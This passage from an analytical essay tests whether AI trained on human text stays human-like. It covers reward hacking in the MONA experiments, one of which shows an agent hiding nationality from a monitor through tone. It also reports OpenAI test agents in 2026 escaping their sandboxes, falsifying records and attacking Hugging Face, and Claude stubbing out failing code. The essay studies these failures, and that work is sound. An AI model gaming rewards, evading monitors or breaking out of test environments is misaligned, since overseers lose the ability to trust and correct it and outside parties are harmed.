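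It is harder to say how novel the successful proofs are. Though Problem 1 dates from 1931 and generations of mathematicians had failed to settle it, Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change in existing methods can solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. On a first look, they thought Astra's six disproofs of Problem 74 used three distinct arguments, while its two disproofs of Problem 1 were essentially the same. Repeated attempts can produce different routes to an answer, as well as raise the chance of finding one.

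### What the scorer has to recognise

Selection works well only with a reliable way to recognise a good output. Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematical word problems. As the number of samples per problem rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when the researchers chose a final answer by majority vote or with a model trained to rate answers, the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, even with the best method. A majority vote can't bring out rare solutions, because it picks the most common answer.

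Even a very good checker can miss correct solutions. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines to write out in Lean, largely because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. A test that accepts only Lean proofs would miss many correct arguments because nobody had formalised them.

Defenders of premise 4 can therefore argue that there is no usable way to score plans for the most frightening aims. Nobody can try 10,000 coup plans and keep the best one. A plan to manipulate a particular official gets one real trial, and a failed trial may alert the victim. The effects of a new weapon show up only in physical tests, which are slow, expensive and may be noticed by other people. An attacker could ask a language model to rate the plans instead, but AlphaEvolve's exploitation of such ratings suggests that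 selection would then favour plans the model rated highly, whether or not they would work.

This argument is strong for large plans in the physical and social world, but much weaker for aims that a computer can test quickly and in private. Someone who wants to break into a piece of software can often run a copy of it and see at once whether an attack gives access. Someone who wants to get a malicious program past a virus scanner can test it against the same scanner at home. Partial progress, which iterated search relies on, is often visible too. Fraud is somewhere in between, because the result of each attempt is clear but each one involves a real person who may report it.

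A scorer that measures something useful can also select a harmful solution, if a harmful route satisfies it. The engineer who times programs only wants a faster one, but her timer gives the best score to a program that signals early that it has finished. Selection can therefore be dangerous even without a scorer for coups.

Outputs are easier to oversee when they are selected than when they are produced in volume. If a company draws 100,000 programs and uses only the best, an expert can spend a day examining that one program, whereas nobody can read every program a model writes for 100,000 customers before someone runs it. The expert might notice that the timer stopped before the calculation finished, even if nobody had predicted the trick. This protection is weaker when the winning output is long or hard to understand, as evolved search programs can be, and it is lost if the system uses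 the winner automatically.

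## Unusual plans made of ordinary steps

Premise 4 can also fail within a single rollout, without any selection among outputs. An agent may need hundreds of steps to finish a task. Each step can be one that most people would take, even though hardly anyone would carry out the whole plan.

### Forty obstacles

It might seem that every long plan is unusual, because long sequences are always improbable. If an agent makes 40 choices and people split evenly on each one, any exact sequence of choices has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion. But this is just as true of the dullest sequence as of the strangest, so it proves nothing about the plan. What counts is the probability of the kind of plan, which is the total for all the sequences that would carry it out. (As with single actions, this depends on how broadly one describes the plan.)

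Now suppose that an agent meets 40 obstacles during a task, such as a failing test, a missing password or a locked folder. At each one, 80% of people would press on and 20% would stop or ask somebody. If the choices are independent, a person presses on all 40 times with a probability of

0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 0.00013

or about one in 7,500. The average person stops eight times. A model that always takes the majority option presses on 40 times in every run. Each of its steps is typical, and the run as a whole is not.

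An agent that gets past 40 obstacles without stopping to ask gives nobody the chance to object. Other people often find out what is going on when someone stops to ask them for something, because a person who asks for a password, for example, has to explain why they need it.

An alarm triggered by improbable behaviour would miss this run. Pressing on has a surprisal of 0.22 nats each time, which adds up to 8.9 nats over the run. An average human run totals about 20 nats, because each stop adds 1.6. Pressing on every time is the most probable exact sequence. An overseer could spot the problem by counting the stops and finding none, but only if they thought to count them.

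The example is consistent with premise 1, because at a temperature of 1 an ideal imitator would press on 40 times only as often as people do. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes the usual choice more likely at each obstacle, so the chance of pressing on rises from 80% to 94%. The chance of pressing on all 40 times then rises to about 9%, more than 600 times the human rate.

Assuming independence may make the run look rarer than it is. If 1% of people never give up, at least 1% will press on all 40 times, and an agent that does the same will resemble a stubborn person. More generally, if each person has a fixed rate of pressing on and these rates average 80%, the share who press on all 40 times is at least about one in 7,500. But people also get tired and run out of time, which would make long unbroken runs rarer than their behaviour at single obstacles suggests.

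### Drift

Because an agent continues from its own earlier steps, a small mistake can take it somewhere that the people it imitates never went, where it is more likely to make another. Ross and Bagnell, two robotics researchers, showed in 2010 that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives their bound as

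expert's score − imitator's score ≲ min{H, εH²}

Here H is the number of steps, each worth at most one point, and ε is the chance that the imitator guesses the expert's action wrongly at any step. The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The result assumes the expert always does the same thing in the same situation.

The square comes from adding up the points lost from the first mistake onward. In a task of H steps, an imitator with error rate ε makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it fails every step from then on, it loses H − t + 1 points. With an error rate of 1%, the average loss is 7 points in a task of 40 steps and 303 points in a task of 400. If each mistake lost only one point, the average losses would be 0.4 and 4 points.

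Language-model agents probably do better than this. People write a great deal about noticing and fixing mistakes, so an agent that breaks a program and reads the error message is in a situation its training text covers well. In theory, errors can also compound less severely when a learner knows how each action will change its situation. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) proves that this knowledge can slow the growth of the loss from H² to H^(3/2).

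The bound also measures lost points, and an agent that has drifted will usually fail. Drift is a bigger problem for the typicality argument if the agent stays competent in a situation that no person has been in. Suppose an agent has worked on one task for three days without a break and then finds notes from a hundred copies of itself. Premise 1 predicts that it will do what people would do in the same situation, but no human text describes anyone in that situation.

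### Approving one step at a time

An overseer who checks every step can still miss the plan they add up to. Suppose the engineer asks the agent to speed up her audio program and also to write the test that measures its speed. The agent writes a test that processes one short clip a hundred times and averages the times. She approves it, since repetition makes timings more reliable. Later the agent makes the program store its results for clips it has already processed, and she approves that too, because caching is good practice. From the second repetition on, the program only looks up the stored result, so the test shows an enormous improvement that users won't get on new recordings.

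*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of them sufficient alone. Ordinary RL encourages it because each action gets credit for later rewards. If the false improvement earns a reward, training makes the agent more likely both to write that kind of test and to add that kind of caching.

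Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), cuts this connection. Ordinary RL trains the agent to choose the action a in situation s that maximises

r(s, a) + the expected sum of later rewards

MONA leaves out the later rewards and adds the overseer's approval:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

To give approval, the overseer estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing the outcome. The agent can still learn to take steps that help much later, but only if the overseer can see why they should help. In the audio example, the agent would be rewarded for a speed test that looked useful to the engineer, and would get no extra reward for a test that made later cheating easy.

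Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three small environments, using the same rewards for both. In one, an agent based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary RL, the agent learned to write correct but very easy tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned high rewards but did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agent earned less reward but wrote better code.

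Another environment involved loan applications. In the artificial data, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched whether their cash flow was positive or negative only 70% of the time. The agent had to rewrite each application without the nationality and then decide using only the rewritten version. With ordinary RL, the agent learned to convey the nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant with $355 left over each year as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, and an otherwise identical English applicant as having very little disposable income. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality didn't catch this. The MONA agent didn't learn to signal nationality this way, and scored about as well as an agent could without knowing it.

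The monitor may not have caused the ordinary agent's secrecy. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the agent still used its code. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before the training began.

The last environment was a grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one block into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera detected this. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one block so that it could push both into the hole and collect the reward twice. The MONA agent, which looked only one step ahead, did not learn to do this. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, agents needed to look further ahead to do the task well, but there was still a range of planning lengths at which they succeeded without cheating.

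MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on results. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers based the approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the agent again learned to signal nationality through its tone. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected answer to each test. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

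MONA sacrifices performance. Farquhar and colleagues say that a MONA agent would find it difficult, if not impossible, to learn AlphaGo's Move 37, because the overseers wouldn't have seen the point of it. They consider the risks from today's systems limited, so they suggest more monitoring for them instead of MONA. Their experiments with language models had only two steps per task, so they demonstrate the idea more than they test it at realistic length.

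MONA in effect enforces premise 2 by rewarding only the plans that the overseer expects to work. It might not help with the 40 obstacles, though. If the overseer thought it reasonable to continue at each one, they would approve every step and the agent would never stop.

### Rewriting Bun

The rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, shows how much ordinary steps can accomplish. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how copies of Claude translated all 535,496 lines of the program, not counting comments, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. He estimates that the job would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year.

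Nearly every step was routine. For each of 1,448 files, one copy of Claude wrote a Rust version that followed the original as closely as possible, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The copies then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and a long list of failing tests. At peak, about 64 copies ran at once and wrote 1,300 lines a minute. The computation would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

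The plan was familiar too. Software teams have moved programs between languages for decades, and Sumner began Bun by porting someone else's code line by line. The scale was unusual. He writes that his team would never have done the rewrite by hand, because it would have meant a year without new features or bug fixes. The model made it practical to do something that people knew how to do but had good reason to avoid.

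Scale alone makes oversight harder. The Rust version has about 780,000 lines, which would take a person reading 500 lines an hour 39 working weeks to read. Sumner read parts of it, checked that the reviewing copies were catching real discrepancies, and relied on a test suite with more than a million checks that didn't depend on the programming language. He also changed the process when something went wrong. When he asked for all the code to compile, Claude began replacing the functions that had errors with empty placeholders. A new rule for the reviewers stopped this within a few hours.

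The rewrite caused 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most occurred where code looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. Sumner says that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has used the new version since June and that barely anyone noticed. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, supports Sumner's claim, having found a then-unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code.

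Bun is a favourable case for premise 4, because a person chose the plan, knew what the result should look like and had a good way to check it. The same number of agents taking equally routine steps would be much harder to oversee if they had chosen the goal themselves.

### The Hugging Face incident

This happened two months later, in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a closed environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the main participant was an internal-only research model running with reduced safeguards.

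The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research went to OpenAI. They found that mistakes in the test had made many agents' tasks impossible. Some of these agents looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal system. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

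Most of what the agents did has obvious human precedents. They asked for help, shared notes, and handed unfinished work to a successor with more time. Coordinators assigned tasks, and other agents delegated parts of them. The agents set up mailboxes, gave one another the right to veto risky changes, and apologised for false alarms. They also misbehaved in familiar ways, such as trying to falsify the records of their own work. Breaking into a company's computers to get information is a well-known crime.

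The reason for the attack is much stranger. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how an automated scorer worked. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce answers that would have passed, but they believed that the scorer would read their records and disqualify them for using the wrong method. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't running such a check. Some agents even took part in experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn something. Human students cheat in exams too, but hundreds of them don't organise within three days to break into an outside company and find out how their exam is marked.

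In a human group of that size, someone is also likely to report the plan, a weakness that these agents seem to have lacked. If each of 700 strangers independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that none of them would is about one in 1,100. But about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model, so their decisions were far from independent. METR examined 533 agents that were on the message board during the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they thought it would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

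METR cautions that its investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors and may have exaggerated how well the attackers coordinated. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed one another's requests. We therefore can't infer from the incident what a pure imitator would do. But it is strong evidence against premise 4 for systems of many trained agents, since recognisable steps added up to conduct with no close human precedent.

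Some of this was foreseeable. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents were already communicating in unexpected ways in May. In early July their activity caused an outage, after which OpenAI paused some tests, fixed a security problem and erased the messages. It approved a restart on July 7, and by the next day agents were leaving messages again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

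The combination still surprised specialists. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called it "an absolutely wild incident" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Overseers had separate evidence of agents cheating, sending messages and getting out of their environments, but they would have had to connect these behaviors to predict a collective attack on another company. That would have been difficult when reading one agent's record at a time, because most records were extremely long and each showed only a small part of the whole. The outage in early July, which did prompt an investigation, came from the combined activity of many agents.

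## How reward training moves a model away from human text

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trained on rewards as well as on human text. According to premise 5, reward training does not move a model far from human practice. But how far it moves a model depends largely on whether ordinary behaviour already earns the reward.

### One update

Suppose a developer trains a model on the engineer's task. The model makes eight rollouts from the same prompt, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if the measured running time has halved and 0 if it hasn't. Two rollouts get a reward of 1. One caches results, and the other sends the finish signal before the work is done.

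The training procedure then works out each rollout's advantage, which is its reward compared with the rewards of the rest of the group. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), this is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Finally, the procedure adjusts the weights to increase

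average of A(x) · ln p(x)

where x is a rollout, A(x) is its advantage and p(x) is the probability that the model gives it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compare this with supervised fine-tuning, which also raises ln p(x), but for texts that come from somewhere else. In RL the texts are the model's own, and the update makes the bad ones less probable.

Training reinforces caching and the false signal equally, because the update depends only on the reward. If all eight rollouts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so training can't directly reinforce a trick that the model never samples. But GRPO reinforces rare successes more strongly than common ones. A lone success among eight has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each success when half succeed. A trick that the model initially uses in one rollout per million has a 55% chance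 of appearing at least once in 800,000 rollouts. Each time training rewards the trick, the model becomes more likely to sample it again.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

To see what the KL penalty does, write p₀ for the starting model's distribution, r(x) for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

Σ p(x) r(x) − β Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / p₀(x)]

To find the best p, define a new distribution

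p\*(x) = p₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β ln [p\*(x) / p₀(x)] + β ln Z. With this in place of r(x), the objective becomes

β ln Z − β KL(p || p\*)

The term β ln Z doesn't depend on p, and the divergence is zero when p = p\* and positive otherwise. The optimum is therefore p\*, the starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for the whole sequence of states an agent goes through.

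*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats this formula as an application of Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, e^(r/β) is the evidence, and the trained model approximates the posterior. On this reading, RL reweights behaviour that the model could already produce. An output with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero, and the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs with the same reward doesn't change. This fits well with the persona selection model, in which later training selects among characters that the base model can already simulate.

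However, reweighting can change probabilities a great deal. The table shows this for a trick with a starting probability of one in a million and a reward of 1.

| β | Trick's share if everything else earns 0 | Trick's share if half of ordinary outputs also earn 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 2 in a million |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 2 in a million |
| 0.07 | 62% | 2 in a million |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 2 in a million |

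With β = 0.1, the trick's probability is multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, before rescaling. With β = 0.05, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million. Halving the penalty turns the trick from a rare output into nearly the only thing the model produces. But if ordinary outputs earn the same reward, the trick stays rare at every β, because their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor.

Many rewards fall between these cases, because an ordinary solution gets some reward and the trick gets more. In the invented figures for the speed test, people cache results 60% of the time and send the finish signal too early once in 100,000 attempts. In this example, caching gets a reward of 0.6, the false signal gets 1 and everything else gets 0. At the optimum, the false signal makes up about 5% of outputs with β = 0.05 and 91% with β = 0.03. In general, a rare output becomes more frequent than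 a common one when its extra reward, divided by β, is greater than the difference in their surprisals. Here the extra reward is 0.4 and the difference in surprisals is 11 nats, so the false signal becomes more frequent than caching when β falls below about 0.036.

Without any penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on whichever output gets the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and say it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Training that maximises reward alone has made models less fluent and more repetitive in translation, summarisation and several other tasks. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian account doesn't yet explain some observations, such as why reward grows roughly with the square root of the divergence during training. The formula also describes the optimum, which a real training run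 may never reach.

### What an imitator can't rule out

The penalty compares the trained policy with a prediction of what people do, which may differ from what they actually do. It therefore keeps a model close to human practice only if the starting model gives very low probabilities to things people would never do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideal imitator can't always do this.

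KL(policy || person) can be large even when KL(person || imitator) and KL(policy || imitator) are both small. Suppose a person would never tamper with the clock, but the imitator and the trained policy each do so with probability 0.5%. Then KL(person || imitator) is only 0.005 nats and KL(policy || imitator) is zero, but KL(policy || person) is infinite because the policy sometimes does something the person never does. Of the three, likelihood training reduces only KL(person || imitator).

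More data should correct an error like this in familiar situations. Cohen and colleagues' main argument is about situations that have never occurred before. They study an idealised method called Solomonoff induction, which covers every hypothesis about people's behaviour that a computer program can express. Each program's starting weight halves for every extra bit of length, and its weight then falls if it predicts the data badly.

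A program that predicts people well can be modified by adding a clause that makes it do whatever earns the most reward once event E has happened. The old and new programs make identical predictions until E, so no data from before E can favour one over the other. The new program has less weight only because it is longer. If the clause takes 20 bits, the new program has 2⁻²⁰ of the old one's weight, or about one in a million. The imitator must therefore assign a little probability to the reward-maximising behaviour, because its data doesn't show what people do after E.

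Theorem 1 turns this into a bound. When an unprecedented event E happens, there is a policy that comes as close as one likes to the highest achievable reward, and its total divergence from the imitator is at most

K(U) + K(E) + K(v) + a constant

in bits, each worth 0.69 nats. K is the length of the shortest program that specifies something. U is the function to maximise, such as the sum of all rewards, and v stands for a number that combines the policy's target with how well the imitator predicted the past. The constant covers the code for searching through possible plans, and is small.

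The bound doesn't depend on how well the people in the data behaved, or on how much data there was. More data leaves fewer simple events unprecedented, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this benefit grows extremely slowly. The bound also covers the rest of the agent's lifetime, because an agent can imitate people until something new happens and then switch, which adds divergence once at the switch and very little afterwards. A switch with a weight of one in a million adds about 14 nats. With β = 0.05, a lead of 1 in total reward offsets 20 nats, which is more than the switch adds.

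The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that a real training method would find it. How dangerous the policy would be depends on a further claim, that an agent in the real world could get near-maximal reward only by taking control of the reward away from people. Cohen and colleagues draw on earlier work to argue for this claim, and someone who rejects the claim can accept the theorem without much alarm.

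It is also unclear how closely real networks resemble the ideal imitator. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) showed that, in robot control, neural networks trained to copy experts became more certain of their predictions in situations far from the demonstrations, when they should have become less certain. The KL penalty became very large in those situations and pulled the robot towards the networks' bad guesses, which made learning slow and unstable. An imitator like this restricts the trained policy too much in new situations. But the robot policies predicted continuous movements with bell curves, so language models may behave differently.

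### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation, while the Mixtral base model wrote the student's. Another model scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, and this score was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

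They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but had difficulty tuning it. Once the agent found a rewarding enough strategy, the penalty made little difference, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. In the formula for the optimum, a modest change in β can take a strategy from rare to dominant, which may explain the difficulty. They instead strictly limited the agent's total divergence from the base model over a conversation to either 10 or 20 nats.

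With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned 0.5 because an empty reply counts as neutral. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. It used most of its budget in the first few turns. After several empty lines, the base model itself predicts more of them, so staying silent uses almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher couldn't force silence throughout, but it still used almost the whole budget moving towards it.

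GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

A budget of 10 nats allows the agent to behave in a way that the base model would about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent's behavior was further from human behavior than from the base model's, as their theory predicts. But they didn't measure the human rate, so this is a guess.

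Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the divergence budget halves the allowed divergence per token, but it did not bring the agent's rate of silence closer to the base model's. Silence was about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. A developer who reports only the divergence per token could therefore miss a large change in behaviour over a long rollout.

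The experiment confirms that RL can find a simple, unlikely behaviour in an imitator and make it permanent with only a small divergence from the base model. It doesn't confirm the more worrying step in the theory, that reward-maximising behaviour is itself simple and therefore easy to find, because silence is simple for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues say that both the base model and the RL were too weak to show the full failure, and that Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic algorithm. The silent teacher also isn't dangerous. The useful result for the typicality argument is that a small divergence from a base model doesn't guarantee human-like behaviour.

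### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about people's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of those hypotheses. These probabilities usually sum to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person for help.

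Suppose there are two hypotheses about the slow program. One gives caching 70%, rewriting the loop 30% and tampering with the clock 0%. The other gives them 60%, 25% and 15%. The pessimistic imitator caches 60% of the time, rewrites the loop 25% of the time, never tampers and asks for help the remaining 15% of the time. An ordinary Bayesian imitator that weighted the hypotheses equally would tamper 7.5% of the time.

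If the true hypothesis about people is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do. Any policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from people, so limiting the first also limits the second. If people never do something, no policy with a finite limit can do it either. Cohen and colleagues can make the chance that the set always contains the true hypothesis as high as they like by including more hypotheses, but the agent must then ask for help more often. In theory, these requests become rare over time.

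Nobody yet knows how to build a good approximation of this imitator. The obvious method is to train several models and take the lowest probability any of them assigns. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, because the same hypothesis might be missing from every model. They also accept that the method would limit the agent's capability, and expect it to allow somewhat superhuman performance but not the best possible.

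### Quantilizers

Another approach limits how much more likely selection can make any action. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It takes a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by how much it expects each to achieve. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the base probabilities.

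The top fraction has a total probability of q, so choosing only from it makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If every action does some hidden amount of harm that is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. In the examples in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer that uses the top 10% does at most 10 times as much harm on average, and one that uses the top 1% does at most 100 times as much.

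A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution can raise an action's probability by at most a factor of 1/q, however high the reward is. A trick with a base probability of one in a million can therefore reach at most one in 10,000 under a top-1% quantilizer, whereas under a KL penalty with β = 0.05 it could reach 99.8%. The same limit applies to an excellent and harmless idea that is equally rare. The quantilizer's safety also depends entirely on the base distribution. If that distribution comes from an imitator that gives too much probability to a harmful action, the quantilizer multiplies the error by up to 1/q.

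MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when they make repeated choices. If an agent picks from the top half of its options at each of 40 steps, a sequence of choices can become up to 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, times as likely as it was under the original distribution. Choosing from the top half of whole plans avoids this, but the agent then has to sample and rank complete plans.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee holds. He treated the designer's true objective as the stated reward plus a part the designer left out. A quantilizer has the best guaranteed performance when the missing part can lower the true objective without limit but raise it only by a limited amount. If the missing part can lower it only by a limited amount, either pure imitation or pure optimisation has a better guarantee. If there is no limit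 in either direction, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards, and the agent that maximised this reward fell over. The quantilizers beat the reward-maximising agents on all three tasks. They did worse than plain imitation on two tasks, and clearly better only on the hopping task, when they copied the top 1% of demonstrations. One of the two tasks where they did worse was a pinball game, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. The guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, but these were networks that learned to approximate one from human play.

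### When the reward has extreme errors

KL penalties have a further weakness if the reward is sometimes wrong by an enormous amount. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as the true value of an output plus an error. They ask what happens if the error is heavy-tailed, which means that very large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.)

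Suppose the chance that the reward overrates an output by more than t is 1/t², for any t above 1. Errors above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a million. If a policy produces outputs with such errors 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model, its average reward rises by about 20, while its KL divergence from the base model is only 0.08 nats. If it instead produces outputs with errors above a million once in 100,000 times, the average reward again rises by about 20, but the divergence is only 0.00015 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed reward, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model, and the true value of its outputs may be no higher than before.

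Such a policy would be hard to catch in tests, because nearly all of its outputs would be ordinary. Kwa and colleagues also suggest that if a developer holds the divergence fixed, training may make the exploits more extreme rather than more frequent. This would contradict premise 5 even though the model's typical behaviour would hardly change.

If errors are instead light-tailed, meaning that very large ones are extremely rare, and are independent of the true value, then weakening the penalty makes the true value rise without limit, as long as it has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which score text according to human preferences. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with an extreme score. Using the best text they found 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence, a large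 amount given that it would raise the average reward by only 0.026. They warn that the errors of real reward models probably aren't independent of the true value, so light tails alone don't make a reward safe.

An engineer can easily create a heavy-tailed reward by accident. If the reward is the old running time divided by the new one, real improvements might score 2 or 3, but a program that normally takes ten seconds and tampers with the clock to show a billionth of a second scores ten billion. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the problem. If every program that is at least twice as fast earns exactly 1, tampering with the clock earns no more than caching, and the best policy under a KL penalty produces the two in the same ratio as the base model.

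### Staying close without a penalty

The best evidence for premise 5 is that RL may keep a model close to its starting point even without a penalty for moving away. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on maths, science questions and tool use, and compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on each task. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no explicit KL penalty. They also trained a robot model to pick up a can.

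Models trained with RL improved at the new task while doing nearly as well as before on unrelated tests. The supervised models forgot much more, especially after training on maths. Forgetting closely tracked the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment, and 71% for the language models. RL reached the same accuracy as supervised training with a much smaller divergence.

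To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science questions. Two learned from the model's own outputs and two from outputs produced elsewhere, and one method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. Only the source of the outputs made much difference. In the image experiment, they also identified the correct answers closest to the original model's behaviour, and a model given supervised training on those answers forgot even less than one trained with RL. The advantage of RL therefore seems to come from the distribution it learns, which stays close to the original because the model generates its own training examples.

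A theorem for rewards of 0 or 1 shows that, under certain conditions, RL converges to the policy that diverges least from the starting model among those that always succeed. If the network can represent any distribution, this policy is the starting model with its failures removed. An imitator trained this way would still use successful strategies in the same proportions as people do.

But even the closest successful policy can be far from the starting model. If the starting model succeeds with probability s, removing its failures gives a divergence of −ln s. This is 1.6 nats when the model succeeds 20% of the time. If only a one-in-a-million trick succeeds, the divergence is 13.8 nats, and the closest successful policy always uses the trick. The theorem therefore supports premise 5 for tasks that ordinary strategies can solve, but offers little reassurance for tasks where only an unusual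 strategy earns reward. The distance is also measured from the model at the start of each training run. If a developer trains a model on a hundred tasks in turn, each run starts from the model the last one produced, so small changes can add up.

The tests measured how well a model kept its old skills, but a model could keep all of them while learning a strategy that no person has used. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest models, and they didn't study RL methods that learn from outputs sampled by an earlier version of the model.

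### Whether developers still use a penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models used RL with a KL penalty towards a purely predictive base model. That is no longer a safe assumption about any particular model. The GRPO runs in *RL's Razor* worked well without an explicit penalty, but they used small open models, so they don't show whether the companies that build the largest models use one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* shows that researchers were still working with the penalised objective in 2026.

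The penalty may also matter less in practice than the formula suggests. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), adding the penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a chosen limit. Studies have found that the penalty lets a model earn more of the measured reward at the same divergence, without improving what the reward was supposed to measure. PPO, another common RL method, also restrains each update. But it limits the change from a recent version of the model, so many small updates over a long run can still move the model far from the base model.

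A defender of premise 5 therefore needs more information, such as the total divergence over whole rollouts and how often the starting model could already earn the reward by ordinary means. Knowing whether a developer used a penalty is not enough.

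## Whether reinforcement learning finds what the base model could not

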